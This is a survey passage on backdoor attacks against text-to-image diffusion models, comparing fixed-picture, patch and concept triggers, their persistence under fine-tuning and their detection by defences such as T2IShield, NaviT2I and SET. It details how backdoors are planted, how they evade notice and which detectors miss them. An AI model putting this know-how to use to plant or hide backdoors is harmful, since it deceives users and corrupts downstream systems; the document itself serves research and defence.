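In Stable Diffusion v1, a trigger is easier for the denoiser to recognise at the start of the prompt. CLIP's text encoder computes each token's vector from only that token and the ones before it, so a trigger at the very start has the same vectors in every prompt. Later in the prompt, its vectors vary with the words before it, and the denoiser has to recognise many versions of it.

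Liu and colleagues built a position requirement into FixedWM, the watermark that should appear only when the trigger follows the second word. To check the quality of pictures with the trigger elsewhere, they computed FID for those prompts as well:

| Share of watermark pairs | FID, no trigger | FID, trigger in another position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (original model) | 28.3 | 29.6 |
| 10% | 31.7 | 32.5 |
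| 50% | 36.6 | 39.7 |
| 100% | 232.9 | 351.9 |

The meaningless word raised FID by 1.3 in the original model, which had no watermark to set off. At the default share of 10%, it raised FID by 0.8, so there is no sign of extra damage from a misplaced trigger. At 50%, the increase was 3.1, which may indicate some leakage. However, a watermark that appeared once in several hundred outputs would hardly affect FID.

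The position requirement also made longer triggers harder to learn. Liu and colleagues tried triggers of one to five tokens. Longer triggers reproduced the watermark image more accurately for NaiveWM, which works in any position, but for FixedWM the error fell and then rose. With three tokens it was about 0.200, much closer to the unmarked model's 0.236 than to the 0.121 of the default two-token trigger. The researchers looked through 100 of the three-token pictures and found almost nothing of the watermark image.

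EvilEdit's trigger seems to work anywhere in the prompt. Wang and colleagues report this and show examples with the trigger near the beginning and at the end. They edit matrices that apply to every token's vector, rather than training the model on prompts with the trigger in a fixed place, so the backdoor works as long as the trigger's vectors stay close enough to those used for the edit. However, they measured the success rate with only one prompt and give no rates for other positions.

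### The surrounding words

Some triggers work only when they are the whole prompt. In the examples by Zhao and colleagues, the bare prompt "[V]" produced the watermark image, but a full sentence containing "[V]" gave an ordinary picture. This suits an owner, who knows the right prompt and doesn't want strangers to come across the watermark. Such a trigger would be little use to an attacker who hopes a user will include it in a longer description.

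Triggers trained with many captions are less sensitive to the words around them. *BlackMirror* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors, reports that triggers placed in varied, natural-sounding prompts consistently produced the target objects or styles. One example is weak evidence because its trigger for a cat is "kitty", and an unaltered model would also draw a cat for "kitty placed on the mantel". Another trigger in the same tests, "latte" for a hacker, doesn't have this problem.

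*Awakening the Hydra* compared simple prompts with complex ones that also described attributes, actions and settings. Its attack worked with both, but slightly better with simple prompts. Its targets were concepts, so a successful output could keep the rest of the scene. A backdoor that produces one fixed picture has to replace everything the user describes, which may become harder as the description gets longer, though nobody appears to have measured this.

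The overlap between embeddings that causes leakage also helps a backdoor work in unfamiliar prompts. Zhai and colleagues trained a backdoor that turned dogs into cats. When they used the trigger with "puppy", a word they say the model had not seen during that training, the model drew a kitten. It had learned to respond to a range of similar embeddings rather than to a list of words.

### Persistence under further training

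People often fine-tune a downloaded model on their own pictures, which can weaken a backdoor even if they don't suspect one. Zhai and colleagues trained a model for 4,000 steps to produce a landscape patch, then fine-tuned it on ordinary captioned pictures. After 10,000 steps, the MSE between the patch area and the target was still only 0.068, which they describe as low.

An MSE of 0.068 is low compared with that of a model with no backdoor, but it doesn't indicate an accurate copy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the typical error is the square root of 0.068, or about a quarter of the full range. Because the MSE is an average, it could come from a mixture of good patches and missing ones. The test was also fairly mild, since both rounds of training used pictures from the same collection, and fine-tuning changes a model little when it already handles the data well.

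The backdoor was much less durable when the trigger appeared in the clean training data. Zhai and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with the trigger added to 20% or 50% of the captions, but kept the pictures normal. The error quickly rose to the level of a model without a backdoor when they put the trigger at the beginning of the caption, as in the original backdoor training, and rose gradually when they put it at random positions.

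Ordinary fine-tuning affects a triggered prompt only as a side effect. In the simplified case of a single projection matrix $W$, one training step on a clean prompt with embedding $c$ changes the matrix by a multiple of $uc^{T}$, where $u$ is the direction that reduces the error. The response to a triggered prompt then shifts by the same multiple of

$$u\,(c^{T}c^{+})$$

This is small if the model already has little error on the clean prompt, or if the two embeddings overlap little. A trigger that is well separated from ordinary prompts should therefore leak less and last longer. Adding the trigger to clean captions removes this protection, because the loss then directly trains the model to produce an ordinary picture for a triggered prompt. A trigger placed at a random position has somewhat different vectors, which would explain why the effect was slower. Removing a backdoor this way requires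 knowing the trigger first.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with an EvilEdit backdoor on captioned Pokémon pictures. Their introduction gives a success rate of up to 90% after 1,500 steps of full fine-tuning, but the section on the experiment gives up to 80% after the same number of steps. The accompanying graph runs to 15,000 steps, so "1,500" is probably a misprint. Its success-rate scale runs from 70% to 100%, which is compatible with either figure. This was a concept-level test, so it doesn't show how well a backdoor that targets a particular photograph would survive. They don't report a fine-tuning test for that version of EvilEdit.

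Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their watermarked model with DreamBooth and inspected the pictures it produced. The trigger still produced the watermark image, but colours and small details had changed. Their examples were a toy and a picture containing the word "WatermarkDM", which people can still recognise after such changes. Zhao and colleagues don't say whether a QR code would still scan.

How much further training weakens the backdoor depends on the type of fine-tuning. In *Awakening the Hydra*, the success rate fell gradually as training continued, and full fine-tuning weakened the backdoor more than LoRA did. If a user keeps the LoRA as a separate file and later removes it, the backdoor returns at full strength.

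### Several backdoors in one model

Models often pass through several hands, and each person who modifies one could add a backdoor. *Awakening the Hydra* simulated eight attackers who planted between 50 and 500 backdoors in the same model, each turning one concept into another. The comparison included BAGM, which can alter either the text encoder or the denoiser, and Nightshade, a data-poisoning method. The table gives results for Stable Diffusion v1.5 with prompts from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images. A human judge decided whether triggered prompts produced the target and whether clean prompts produced what they described:

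| Method | Success, 50 backdoors | Success, 500 backdoors | Correct clean output, 50 | Correct clean output, 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydra | 99% | 98% | 98% | 97% |
| Nightshade | 82% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| Struppek and colleagues | 74% | 63% | 91% | 81% |
| BAGM | 68% | 59% | 75% | 58% |
| Chou and colleagues | 0% | 0% | 36% | 30% |

With more backdoors, most of the older methods became less reliable, and all of them did more damage to clean prompts. Hydra avoids most of these problems by choosing triggers that interfere little with each other and by training on clean prompts as well as triggered ones. The method of Chou and colleagues failed even with 50 backdoors, but they designed it to make one trigger produce one fixed picture, and this test required it to learn dozens of pairs of concepts. Its scores of zero therefore don't show how many fixed pictures it could plant.

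Backdoors planted later can also weaken earlier ones. In another experiment, *Awakening the Hydra* applied six attack methods to the same model one after another, with eight or nine target concepts each. Hydra's success rate was 98% when it was applied last, 93% when fourth and 89% when first. Most of the older methods often had considerably larger drops in success rate when they were applied first.

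These experiments all used concepts as targets. Wang and colleagues did the same when they tested five simultaneous EvilEdit backdoors, each of which made its trigger produce something the model could already generate, such as a llama or a lemon. No one appears to have published a test of several fixed target images in one text-to-image model, each with its own trigger. The serial numbers that Zhao and colleagues propose don't require this, because each copy of the model would contain only one target image.

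The closest evidence is from the backdoored word vectors of Wu, Zhang and colleagues, where the targets of three triggers blended into each other. A denoiser has far more capacity than a single word vector, so storing the pictures may be easier for it than keeping the triggers apart. If the embeddings of two triggers overlap, training the model to produce the second picture also changes its response to the first trigger. Training on both pictures together could correct this, but the model would have to distinguish the triggers from each other as well as from clean prompts.

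## Image targets and concept targets compared

Most attacks on image generators have only one kind of target, so comparing picture targets with concept targets usually also means comparing two methods. Zhai and colleagues came closest to a controlled test. Besides their corner patch, they planted backdoors that swap one object for another or impose a style. All these backdoors used Stable Diffusion v1.4, the same invisible trigger, the same batch size and equal weights for the backdoor and normal behaviour.

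### Patches, objects and styles in one framework

The object backdoors turn dogs into cats, or motorbikes into bicycles. To plant the first, the training program takes a real picture of a cat, changes "cat" to "dog" in its caption and adds the trigger. It then trains the denoiser to respond to the altered caption as a frozen copy of the original model responds to the true one:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c^{+}_{\text{dog}}) - \hat\epsilon(z_t,t,c_{\text{cat}})\rVert_2^2\right]$$

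Here $z$ is the latent of the cat picture, $c_{\text{cat}}$ is the embedding of its caption, and $c^{+}_{\text{dog}}$ is the embedding of the altered caption. The style backdoors work the same way, but the frozen copy gets the original caption with a few words such as "oil painting" added. In both cases the frozen copy can already draw the target. The patch is new to the model, so training the patch backdoor requires the usual noise loss.

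| Target | Training steps | Attack success rate | FID on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | – | 12.97 |
| Three patches | 2,000 | 88.5–98.8% | 13.00–13.44 |
| Dog to cat | 8,000 | 65.8% | 12.75 |
| Motorbike to bicycle | 8,000 | 73.0% | 12.95 |
| Black-and-white photo | 8,000 | 75.7% | 13.16 |
| Watercolour | 8,000 | 60.1% | 13.25 |
| Oil painting | 8,000 | 64.9% | 13.16 |

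The least successful patch did better than the most successful object or style, with a quarter of the training. Pictures generated without a trigger got little worse in any of these tests. The object backdoors lowered FID slightly. Zhai and colleagues suggest that swapping one concept for another disturbs the model's overall output less than adding foreign pixels does, but the differences in FID are under half a point.

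A further experiment trained one model on a patch, an object swap and a style, each with its own trigger. Training used the patch only 10% of the time and each of the others 45% of the time. Over 8,000 steps of 32 examples, that is roughly 26,000 examples for the patch and 115,000 for each of the others. The patch still succeeded in 98.1% of cases, compared with 61.8% for the object swap and 72.9% for the style.

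Zhai and colleagues conclude from the training curves that diffusion models learn pixel information faster than semantic information. The patch stopped improving after about 2,000 steps, and the objects and styles after about 8,000. But the curves use different metrics, MSE for the patch and the CLIP score between the picture and the target text for the objects and styles.

The targets differ in three ways besides whether they consist of pixels or meaning. The patch is identical in every picture, so the corner it occupies is close to the single-target case, where the correct output doesn't depend on the seed, whereas a cat has to fit the pose, lighting and background of each new scene. The patch also leaves the user's request intact, while a cat contradicts the word "dog". Lin and colleagues suggest that targets that don't conflict with the prompt may be easier to plant. The object backdoors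 were also trained on only 500 pictures, each used about 250 times, while the patch and style backdoors used a large general collection.

The results would therefore fit equally well with the explanation that a constant addition is easier to learn than a change that varies with the prompt. If so, the advantage might not extend to a whole fixed picture, which is constant but contradicts everything the user asked for. Zhai and colleagues didn't test one. Concept targets also aren't always slow to plant, since EvilEdit redirects a word's meaning in about a second.

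### Three different classifiers

The success rates come from three separately trained classifiers. The patch classifier was trained to distinguish photographs with the patch pasted in from photographs without it, and was over 95% accurate. The object classifier was trained on photographs of the two objects and was over 90% accurate. The style classifier was trained on pictures that Stable Diffusion had generated with and without the style words, and was over 95% accurate.

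Classifier errors could account for some of the gap. Suppose the object classifier is right exactly 90% of the time, whichever object is present. If the backdoor really works in a share $p$ of cases, the measured rate is

$$0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$$

A perfect backdoor would then score only 90%, and the measured 73.0% would correspond to a true rate of about 79%. With 95% accuracy, the best style result, 75.7%, would also correspond to about 79%. Both corrected rates are still far below the best patch result.

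A larger uncertainty is how well the classifiers work on generated pictures. A classifier trained on photographs may make more mistakes on generated animals, particularly a creature that is half dog and half cat. Zhai and colleagues give no success rates for the original model when prompted with the target text, such as "a cat" or "an oil painting". Those rates would show how high each backdoor could reasonably score.

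The three tests also set different standards for success. A blurred patch may pass because it is visible, while a picture with some brushwork may fail as an oil painting. So the tests are good evidence that patches train quickly and work reliably, but they don't establish that a patch is easier than an object by any particular margin.

### The benchmark's results

BackdoorDM covers more methods. For most targets, Lin and colleagues had GPT-4o answer questions about each picture, which gives a success rate and the share of the remaining prompt that still appeared. The table shows results for Stable Diffusion v1.5:

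| Attack | Target | Success | Rest of triggered prompt kept | Details of clean prompts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | Patch | 99.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |
| Zhai and colleagues | Object | 40.3% | 82.2% | 83.9% |
| Struppek and colleagues | Object, by replacing the prompt | 96.8% | 5.5% | 83.4% |

EvilEdit's text version scored 61.1% here, compared with 100% in its developers' zebra test. The fixed-image attack by Chou and colleagues isn't in the table because it was measured by MSE, which was 0.001. Its FID on clean prompts was 28.8, compared with 21.3 for the patch, and it took 105,773 seconds (about 29 hours) to plant.

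The attack by Struppek and colleagues replaces the whole prompt, which is why it succeeds so often and also why it keeps so little of what the user wrote. If the target prompt describes only a cat, "a dog on a bench" produces a cat without the bench. The benchmark classes this as object replacement, but the attack handles the user's request more like a whole-image backdoor.

How much of the request survives therefore depends mainly on how much of the picture the backdoor changes. A patch is an image target and preserves more of the scene than either object attack, while a whole fixed picture is meant to preserve none of it. An object swap, which is a concept target, can leave most of the scene unchanged. Zhai and colleagues found that in a swap between a dog and a cat, the trigger's attention concentrated on the features that distinguish the two animals, such as the nose, whiskers and ears.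 When the target was a style, the attention was spread over the whole picture.

The rows can't be ranked directly. An MSE of 0.001 can't be converted into a score based on GPT-4o's answers, and Lin and colleagues treat most measures as comparable only within one type of target. The attacks also used different training data and ran for different numbers of steps, so the fixed-image attack's higher FID may come as much from its training set as from its target.

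Even the ranking of the attacks can change with the model. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, the patch was slightly ahead of the attack by Struppek and colleagues. On v2.0, the patch scored 67.7% and the other attack 83.7%, according to a table on AlphaNeural, a site that hosts copies of the benchmark's models. These results need some caution because two rows of the benchmark's own table for v2.0 have identical figures, which may be a copying error.

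All the v1.5 figures come from the first version of the benchmark, dated February 2025. Lin and colleagues revised it that July and published it at the NeurIPS conference later that year. The published version still covers nine attacks and four defences, and it still includes no method that plants both a whole fixed picture and a concept under otherwise equal conditions.

Running times depend more on the method than on the kind of target. Zhao and colleagues planted a whole picture in minutes, while attacks with concept targets take from a second to half a day. EvilEdit does take longer when the target is a photograph, because it then needs a search before the edit.

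### Damage that average scores miss

A comparison in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* shows how much the verdict on side effects depends on the measure. It includes the fixed-picture method of Chou and colleagues alongside several concept attacks on Stable Diffusion v1.5:

| Attack | Success | FID on clean prompts | LPIPS on clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
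| None (original model) | – | 24.49 | 0 |
| Chou and colleagues | 90.8% | 24.48 | 0.67 |
| Struppek and colleagues | 97.6% | 24.81 | 0.18 |
| EvilEdit | 100% | 24.21 | 0.19 |
| Huang and colleagues | 74.5% | 24.43 | 0.47 |
| IBA | 66.2% | 48.70 | 0.55 |
| SemBD | 100% | 23.83 | 0.33 |

The method of Chou and colleagues did not worsen FID, although LPIPS showed that it changed clean pictures more than any other attack in the table. Both can be true because FID can stay the same when every picture changes, as long as the collection as a whole looks as good as before.

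The fixed picture may not be the cause of the high LPIPS. Chou and colleagues' method includes ordinary training, which can itself move a model away from its original output. IBA, which uses sentence structure as its trigger and alters the text encoder, did badly on both measures even though its target is a concept.

Damage from a concept-level backdoor can also be concentrated in a narrow range of prompts that general tests rarely cover. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, studied a version of the attack by Struppek and colleagues in which a trigger adds the style "black-and-white photo". They wrote 120 prompts without the trigger that asked for this style in various ways, such as "grayscale photo", and 120 matching prompts with neutral words. The backdoor had damaged the style it was meant to add, so some of the requests for black-and-white pictures produced colour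 ones.

They measured the change in the text embedding of each prompt as

$$1-\cos\big(E(y),\,\tilde E(y)\big)$$

where $E$ is the original encoder and $\tilde E$ the backdoored one. On average, the change was 9.4 times as large for the black-and-white prompts as for the neutral ones. For a blurry style the ratio was 3.2, and for a backdoor with a dog as its target it was 1.5. The match between picture and prompt, as scored by CLIP, fell by as much as a third for the black-and-white prompts but hardly changed for the neutral ones.

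Chen and Zhu explain this by the two goals of the attack. Training pulls triggered prompts towards the target's embedding while holding the target itself roughly in place, so the surrounding region has to stretch. If $x_0$ is the target, $\delta$ a small difference in meaning and $\Delta f$ the change in the embedding, then

$$\Delta f(x_0+\delta) \approx \Delta f(x_0) + J\delta$$

where the matrix $J$ describes how quickly the change varies around the target. The first term can be small while $J$ is large. The prompt at the centre then hardly moves, but its neighbours do. Their measurements support this, since the changes varied more sharply near the target style than elsewhere and lay mostly along a few directions.

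Tests on general captions can easily miss such damage. If one caption in 1,000 asks for the affected style and the CLIP score for those captions drops by 0.10, the average over all captions falls by only 0.0001. This casts some doubt on the small side effects reported for many concept-level backdoors, because they were usually measured on general captions.

The finding may not hold for every concept, however. For the dog backdoor, dog-related prompts lost no more on average than the others. Chen and Zhu point to larger losses among the worst-affected dog prompts, but the evidence is weak. At the worst 5% mark, the loss was 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for unrelated ones, and at the worst 1% mark, the unrelated prompts did slightly worse. Textual Inversion, which does not change the encoder's weights, also had little effect on clean prompts.

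Chen and Zhu did not test image targets or backdoors in the denoiser. A new photograph has no word of its own whose meaning could deteriorate, and the known damage from image targets occurs mostly around the trigger. For example, prompts containing "a photo of" drifted towards Zhao and colleagues' watermark. But a photograph does have subjects, and nobody appears to have tested whether a planted picture of a lighthouse would spoil ordinary requests for lighthouses.

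### What a user would notice

A user who sets off a whole-image backdoor by accident will know at once that something is wrong. If they try again with a new seed, they will get the same photograph. After an ordinary mistake, a new seed still produces a different picture.

A swapped object is easier to overlook. Someone who asks for a dog and gets a cat may blame the model's usual unreliability. In BackdoorDM's tests, about one in six requested details was missing even from images generated from clean prompts. If the swap works only 40% of the time, a second attempt will probably produce a dog, and the user will forget about the error.

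Styles and biases are even less noticeable. A black-and-white photo is a reasonable answer to a prompt that doesn't mention colour. A backdoor that made most doctors men, or put a certain brand of drink on the table, could produce pictures that each look normal. Only a pattern across many pictures would reveal it, and an individual user might never see enough of them. A fixed picture can't go unnoticed in this way, because users can recognise it when it repeats.

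A patch falls somewhere in between. It leaves the rest of the scene intact but appears in the same place each time, so a user would probably notice an odd landscape in the corner. But a small logo might pass for the mark of the company that runs the service. The preservation rates in BackdoorDM measure how much of the request remains in the image, so they don't show how often people would be suspicious. The patch has the highest rate in the table, yet many people would spot it sooner than a change of style.

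How much conspicuousness matters also depends on how often the trigger turns up by chance. SemBD, the attack that *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* introduces, makes this a practical concern because its trigger is a meaning instead of a fixed word. One example is a cat chasing a butterfly in a garden, however the user phrases it. The attack extends EvilEdit's objective to many phrasings at once. For each projection matrix, it minimises

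$$\sum_i \lVert W^{*}c_{tr}^{(i)} - Wc_{ta}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\sum_j \lVert W^{*}c_{part}^{(j)} - Wc_{part}^{(j)}\rVert_2^2$$

Each $c_{tr}^{(i)}$ is the embedding of one description of the scene, and each $c_{part}^{(j)}$ is the embedding of a fragment with only part of the meaning. The second sum keeps the model's response to fragments normal, much as EvilEdit's list protects single words. After training on 11 phrasings, the backdoor responded to all 100 new phrasings that GPT-5 wrote.

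Adding the second sum cut the share of fragments that set off the backdoor on v1.5 from 78% to 3%. Complete sentences with one element missing were harder to separate. On v1.5, 18% of prompts without the garden still triggered the backdoor, and on Stable Diffusion XL, 38% of prompts without the cat did. Unrelated prompts never triggered it on either model.

An ordinary user could describe such a scene without copying a suspicious word from anyone, and if every version of it returned the same photograph, the backdoor would soon attract attention. SemBD's target is instead a description of several related things, which the model draws differently each time. The objective would also allow $c_{ta}$ to be an embedding found from a photograph, but the repeated picture would make the backdoor easier to notice.

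### Which target suits which purpose

A conspicuous target is not a drawback when the person who planted the backdoor also types the trigger. For a model owner, a particular QR code is far better evidence of ownership than a cat. Any model will sometimes draw a cat, so the owner would need many outputs to make a statistical case. The owner also doesn't need the image to reflect the rest of the prompt.

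Some attackers need one exact picture because they want people to recognise it. They may want to make a company's model display a private photograph or, as in SilentBadDiffusion, a copyrighted work that can support a lawsuit. An attacker who wants to get forbidden content past a word filter needs only a concept, which also gives more variety.

Concept targets suit an attacker who wants to influence other people's pictures without being noticed. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* considers users who generate training data for other systems with a downloaded model. Thousands of copies of one photograph would be easy to find and remove from that data, but a slight shift in what the pictures show could carry over into the systems trained on them. Advertising also works better when the product fits the scene, as Jang and colleagues' logos do.

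## Detecting and removing a planted picture

Most published defences check each prompt as it arrives, to stop a planted picture before a user sees it. They run the model on the prompt, measure something inside the model or in its output, and reject the prompt if the measurement looks abnormal. Other defences reword the prompt to break the trigger, or change the model's weights to remove the backdoor.

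### Why replacing the whole picture leaves traces

When a trigger makes an image generator produce one fixed picture, the rest of the prompt has no effect. *Efficient Input-level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* calls this trigger dominance. Older detectors for image classifiers relied on it, because a classifier's trigger usually determines the output regardless of the rest of the input. The paper argues that in image generators, trigger dominance holds only when the backdoor alters the entire picture.

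The researchers tested this by masking one token at a time in 500 prompts and measuring how the share of strongly active neurons changed. With VillanDiffusion, the fixed-picture method of Chou and colleagues, masking an ordinary word in a triggered prompt changed this share very little, while masking part of the trigger changed it much more. With BadT2I, the method of Zhai and colleagues, and with EvilEdit, masking ordinary words still affected the share because the model was drawing the rest of the scene.

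Cross-attention shows the same contrast. The developers of the T2IShield detector found that a trigger in the prompt can make the attention maps of different words alike, which they named the assimilation phenomenon. Lin and colleagues saw this in their plots for VillanDiffusion's fixed picture but not for EvilEdit's object replacement, perhaps because replacing one object has little influence on the other words. A more fine-grained detector might still be able to use a mismatch, such as the map for "dog" covering a cat.

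In *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2024) found no assimilation in Textual Inversion backdoors either, although the attacker builds those from photographs. An image target therefore doesn't produce assimilation by itself.

### Comparing attention maps and finished pictures

T2IShield uses two tests to detect assimilation. The simpler one, FTT, measures how much the maps differ from their average, using the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). Suppose a picture has only two positions and the prompt has two words. If "dog" has the weights (0.8, 0.2) and "bench" has (0.2, 0.8), their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each map is about 0.42 from it. If a trigger makes both maps (0.5, 0.5), the distance is zero, which is suspicious. The second test, CDA, uses covariance matrices to capture finer relations between the maps and a trained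 classifier to make the decision.

UFID, another detector, needs only finished pictures, so someone without access to the weights can use it. It makes several altered versions of the prompt, generates a picture from each and measures how similar the pictures are. Altered versions of "a dog on a bench" normally produce different dogs and benches, but if the prompt triggers a fixed picture, they repeatedly produce that same picture.

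This makes UFID slow. In the tests of neuron activation, it generated four pictures per prompt and took 33 seconds, compared with about 7.5 seconds for T2IShield. A service would have to run UFID on every prompt, including clean ones.

### Measuring changes during denoising

Newer detectors examine how the model's internal state changes from step to step, or how it reacts to interference. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, concentrate on the marker that ends the prompt, whose vector carries a summary of the whole text. If $M_i^j$ is the attention map of token $i$ at step $j$, and $L$ is the position of the end marker, their simpler score is

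$$\sum_j\left[\lVert M_L^{j+1}-M_L^{j}\rVert_F-\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i=1}^{L-1}\lVert M_i^{j+1}-M_i^{j}\rVert_F\right]$$

This score compares how fast the end marker's attention map changes with the average for the other tokens. It is mostly positive for clean prompts and negative for triggered ones. According to Wang and colleagues, attention normally moves from the end marker to the important words, and a trigger slows this down. A second version of the score also models how the maps influence each other. Both versions use only the first five or six denoising steps and take about 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, roughly a tenth of T2IShield's time on the same hardware.

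Detection improved with longer prompts. In a test on Struppek and colleagues' text-encoder attack, it was nearly perfect for prompts of 60 tokens or more. The researchers suspect that the trigger has to override more words in a longer prompt, which makes the anomaly stronger.

NaviT2I, the detector based on neuron activations, stops after the first step. It masks each content word in turn and calculates

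$$V_k=\frac{\delta(y,y_k)}{\lVert E(y)-E(y_k)\rVert_2}$$

where $y$ is the prompt, $y_k$ is the prompt with content word $k$ masked, $\delta$ is the resulting change in the denoiser's activations, and $E$ is the text encoder. A word is suspicious if it changes the activations much more than its effect on the text embedding would suggest. The final score divides the largest $V_k$ by the average of the lower ones, so a single outlier stands out. This takes 1.2 seconds per prompt.

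*Backdoor Sentinel* is designed for an outside auditor who can't see a company's weights but can obtain a log of its noise predictions. Its detector, TNC-Detect, calculates the mean squared difference between consecutive predictions:

$$\mathrm{MSE}(\hat\epsilon_t,\hat\epsilon_{t-1})$$

It uses 500 clean prompts to set a limit for each step, then flags a prompt that exceeds the limit at any step. In the paper's tests, triggered prompts caused sharp jumps at certain steps.

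For a fixed picture, such jumps are not an obvious consequence of the mathematics. In the ideal single-picture case, a sampler that adds no fresh noise moves the latent to $z_{t-1}=a'z_0+s'\epsilon^*$, where $a'$ and $s'$ are the next proportions of picture and noise. The best noise prediction at the next step is then

$$\frac{z_{t-1}-a'z_0}{s'}=\epsilon^*$$

which is the same as before, so the difference is zero. The observed jumps must come from something this case leaves out. Likely causes are guidance, errors in the trained network and the fresh noise added by DDPM, the sampler in these experiments.

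Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Exposes the Trigger*, interfere with cross-attention and measure the reaction. They multiply the attention scores $S$ by a factor $\lambda$ before the softmax and calculate how far the output moves:

$$D(\lambda)=\mathrm{MSE}\big(\mathrm{softmax}(\lambda S)V,\ \mathrm{softmax}(S)V\big)$$

The detector SET does this with five factors between 0.2 and 20 during the first five steps. It learns the usual range of reactions from 1,000 clean prompts and flags any prompt whose reaction falls too far outside that range.

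Li and colleagues prove that the average shift near $\lambda=1$ is about $\Gamma(\lambda-1)^2$, and that clean and triggered prompts are distinguishable there if they have different values of $\Gamma$. They don't prove that the values differ, and the factors used in practice are far from 1, so the support for the method comes from its experimental results.

### Results for pictures and concepts

The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the probability that a random triggered prompt gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The table combines results from the papers on NaviT2I, Dynamic Attention Analysis, TNC-Detect and SET, which also retested some of the other detectors. A range shows the lowest and highest figures, and a dash means that no figure clearly refers to the patch:

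| Detector | Whole picture (VillanDiffusion) | Corner patch (BadT2I) | Object replacement (EvilEdit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, FTT | 73–89% | 42–51% | 36–57% |
| T2IShield, CDA | 86–98% | 51–71% | 45–64% |
| UFID | 96–100% | 45–62% | 43–53% |
| Dynamic Attention Analysis | 75–99% | – | 77–80% |
| NaviT2I | 99–100% | 86–97% | 71–86% |
| TNC-Detect | 100% | 96–97% | 80% |
| SET | 100% | – | 83% |

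The backdoor that produces a whole picture was easier to detect than EvilEdit, which replaces an object, in almost every comparison. The exception is the simpler version of Dynamic Attention Analysis, which scored 75% for the whole picture and 79% for EvilEdit when Li and colleagues retested it. Its developers had measured 99% and 78%.

The patch is also an image target, yet T2IShield and UFID could barely detect it. Most of the scene can still vary, so each word in the prompt keeps its separate influence and repeated outputs differ. In the NaviT2I tests, T2IShield scored 94% to 95% on the version of Struppek and colleagues' attack that replaces the entire prompt, even though that attack's target is a description. Detection by these methods depends more on how much of the prompt the backdoor overrides than on whether the target is an image.

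The evidence on whole pictures comes from a single planting method, VillanDiffusion. *Backdoor Sentinel* says this method is easy to detect because its outputs are highly consistent and it often changes the model's parameters considerably. Any backdoor that produces a fixed picture would have consistent outputs, but the large parameter changes may be due to VillanDiffusion's long training. None of the papers in the table tested a picture planted with Zhao and colleagues' weight penalty, or a photograph bound to a trigger with EvilEditVTA. Those backdoors might be harder to detect.

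*Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, from September 2026, does not test VillanDiffusion, so it provides no evidence on this point. Its detector, NDDL, summarises the attention, latent and predicted noise at each step and learns from clean prompts how that summary normally changes. It flags a prompt when the next step differs too much from the prediction. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, the paper reports AUROCs of 99.2% for BadT2I and 98.6% for EvilEdit. NDDL might also work on a whole picture, since it looks for any unusual development, but the paper doesn't test this.

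The study also reports an AUROC of 85.8% for T2IShield on EvilEdit, while the other papers report between 36% and 64%. The cause is unclear, but the studies used different prompts. *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models* used prompts from DiffusionDB, which were written by users of image generators, while three of the four papers in the table used captions from COCO. Small differences between detectors' scores in different papers are therefore weak evidence that one detector is better than another.

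The papers also differ on which denoising steps are most informative. NaviT2I uses only the first step, while NDDL worked best between steps 16 and 30 of 50 and worst before step 16. In *Backdoor Sentinel*, a DreamBooth backdoor disturbed the noise predictions mainly in the middle and later steps, and NaviT2I's AUROC fell to 66%. A fixed picture can influence the prediction from the start, which fits NaviT2I's strong results on VillanDiffusion.

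### Detection in everyday use

A detector can score well on these tests and still raise many false alarms. NaviT2I classified 98.9% of prompts correctly in one VillanDiffusion test, in which half the prompts contained the trigger. If all the errors were false alarms, it rejected 2.2% of the clean prompts. At that rate, if one prompt in 10,000 contained the trigger, a service would reject about 220 clean prompts for each planted picture it stopped. A stricter threshold would reduce the false alarms, and with an AUROC near 100%, it could do so while still catching most triggers. It would miss many more triggers with a concept-level backdoor such as EvilEdit.

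Some attackers now design backdoors specifically to avoid detection, and most detectors do worse on them.

Checking prompts also can't reveal a backdoor until someone types the trigger. For the older backdoors with triggers in the starting noise, a defender can reconstruct the trigger from the model. In BackdoorDM, Lin and colleagues found that TERD, which works this way, correctly classified every clean and triggered input for three such attacks. A text trigger is harder to reconstruct because there are so many possible words and phrases, and several parts of the model process them.

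These detectors can prevent an owner who has planted a picture as a watermark from checking for it. The owner's test prompt contains the trigger, so a service that screens prompts may reject it before the picture appears. This could happen even if the service doesn't know about the watermark and screens prompts only to protect its users.

### Rewording the prompt

A service can also alter every prompt slightly, without checking which ones are suspicious. Chew and colleagues replace foreign characters with the Latin letters they resemble, swap some words for synonyms or translations, and introduce small spelling errors. "Beautiful car" might become "beautful car", which still describes a car but no longer matches the trigger exactly.

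They tested this on Stable Diffusion v1.4 and counted a success when CLIP assigned the output to the same class as the target. FID refers to clean prompts:

| Attack and trigger | Success, before | Success, after | FID, before | FID, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 99% | 28% | 28.9 | 22.7 |
| VillanDiffusion, "mignneko" | 100% | 30% | 38.7 | 26.1 |
| Struppek and colleagues, either of two characters | 100% | 0% | 41.4 | 31.3 |
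| Textual Inversion, "beautiful car" | 100% | 0% | 38.0 | 31.1 |
| Textual Inversion, "[V]" | 100% | 0% | 41.9 | 31.1 |

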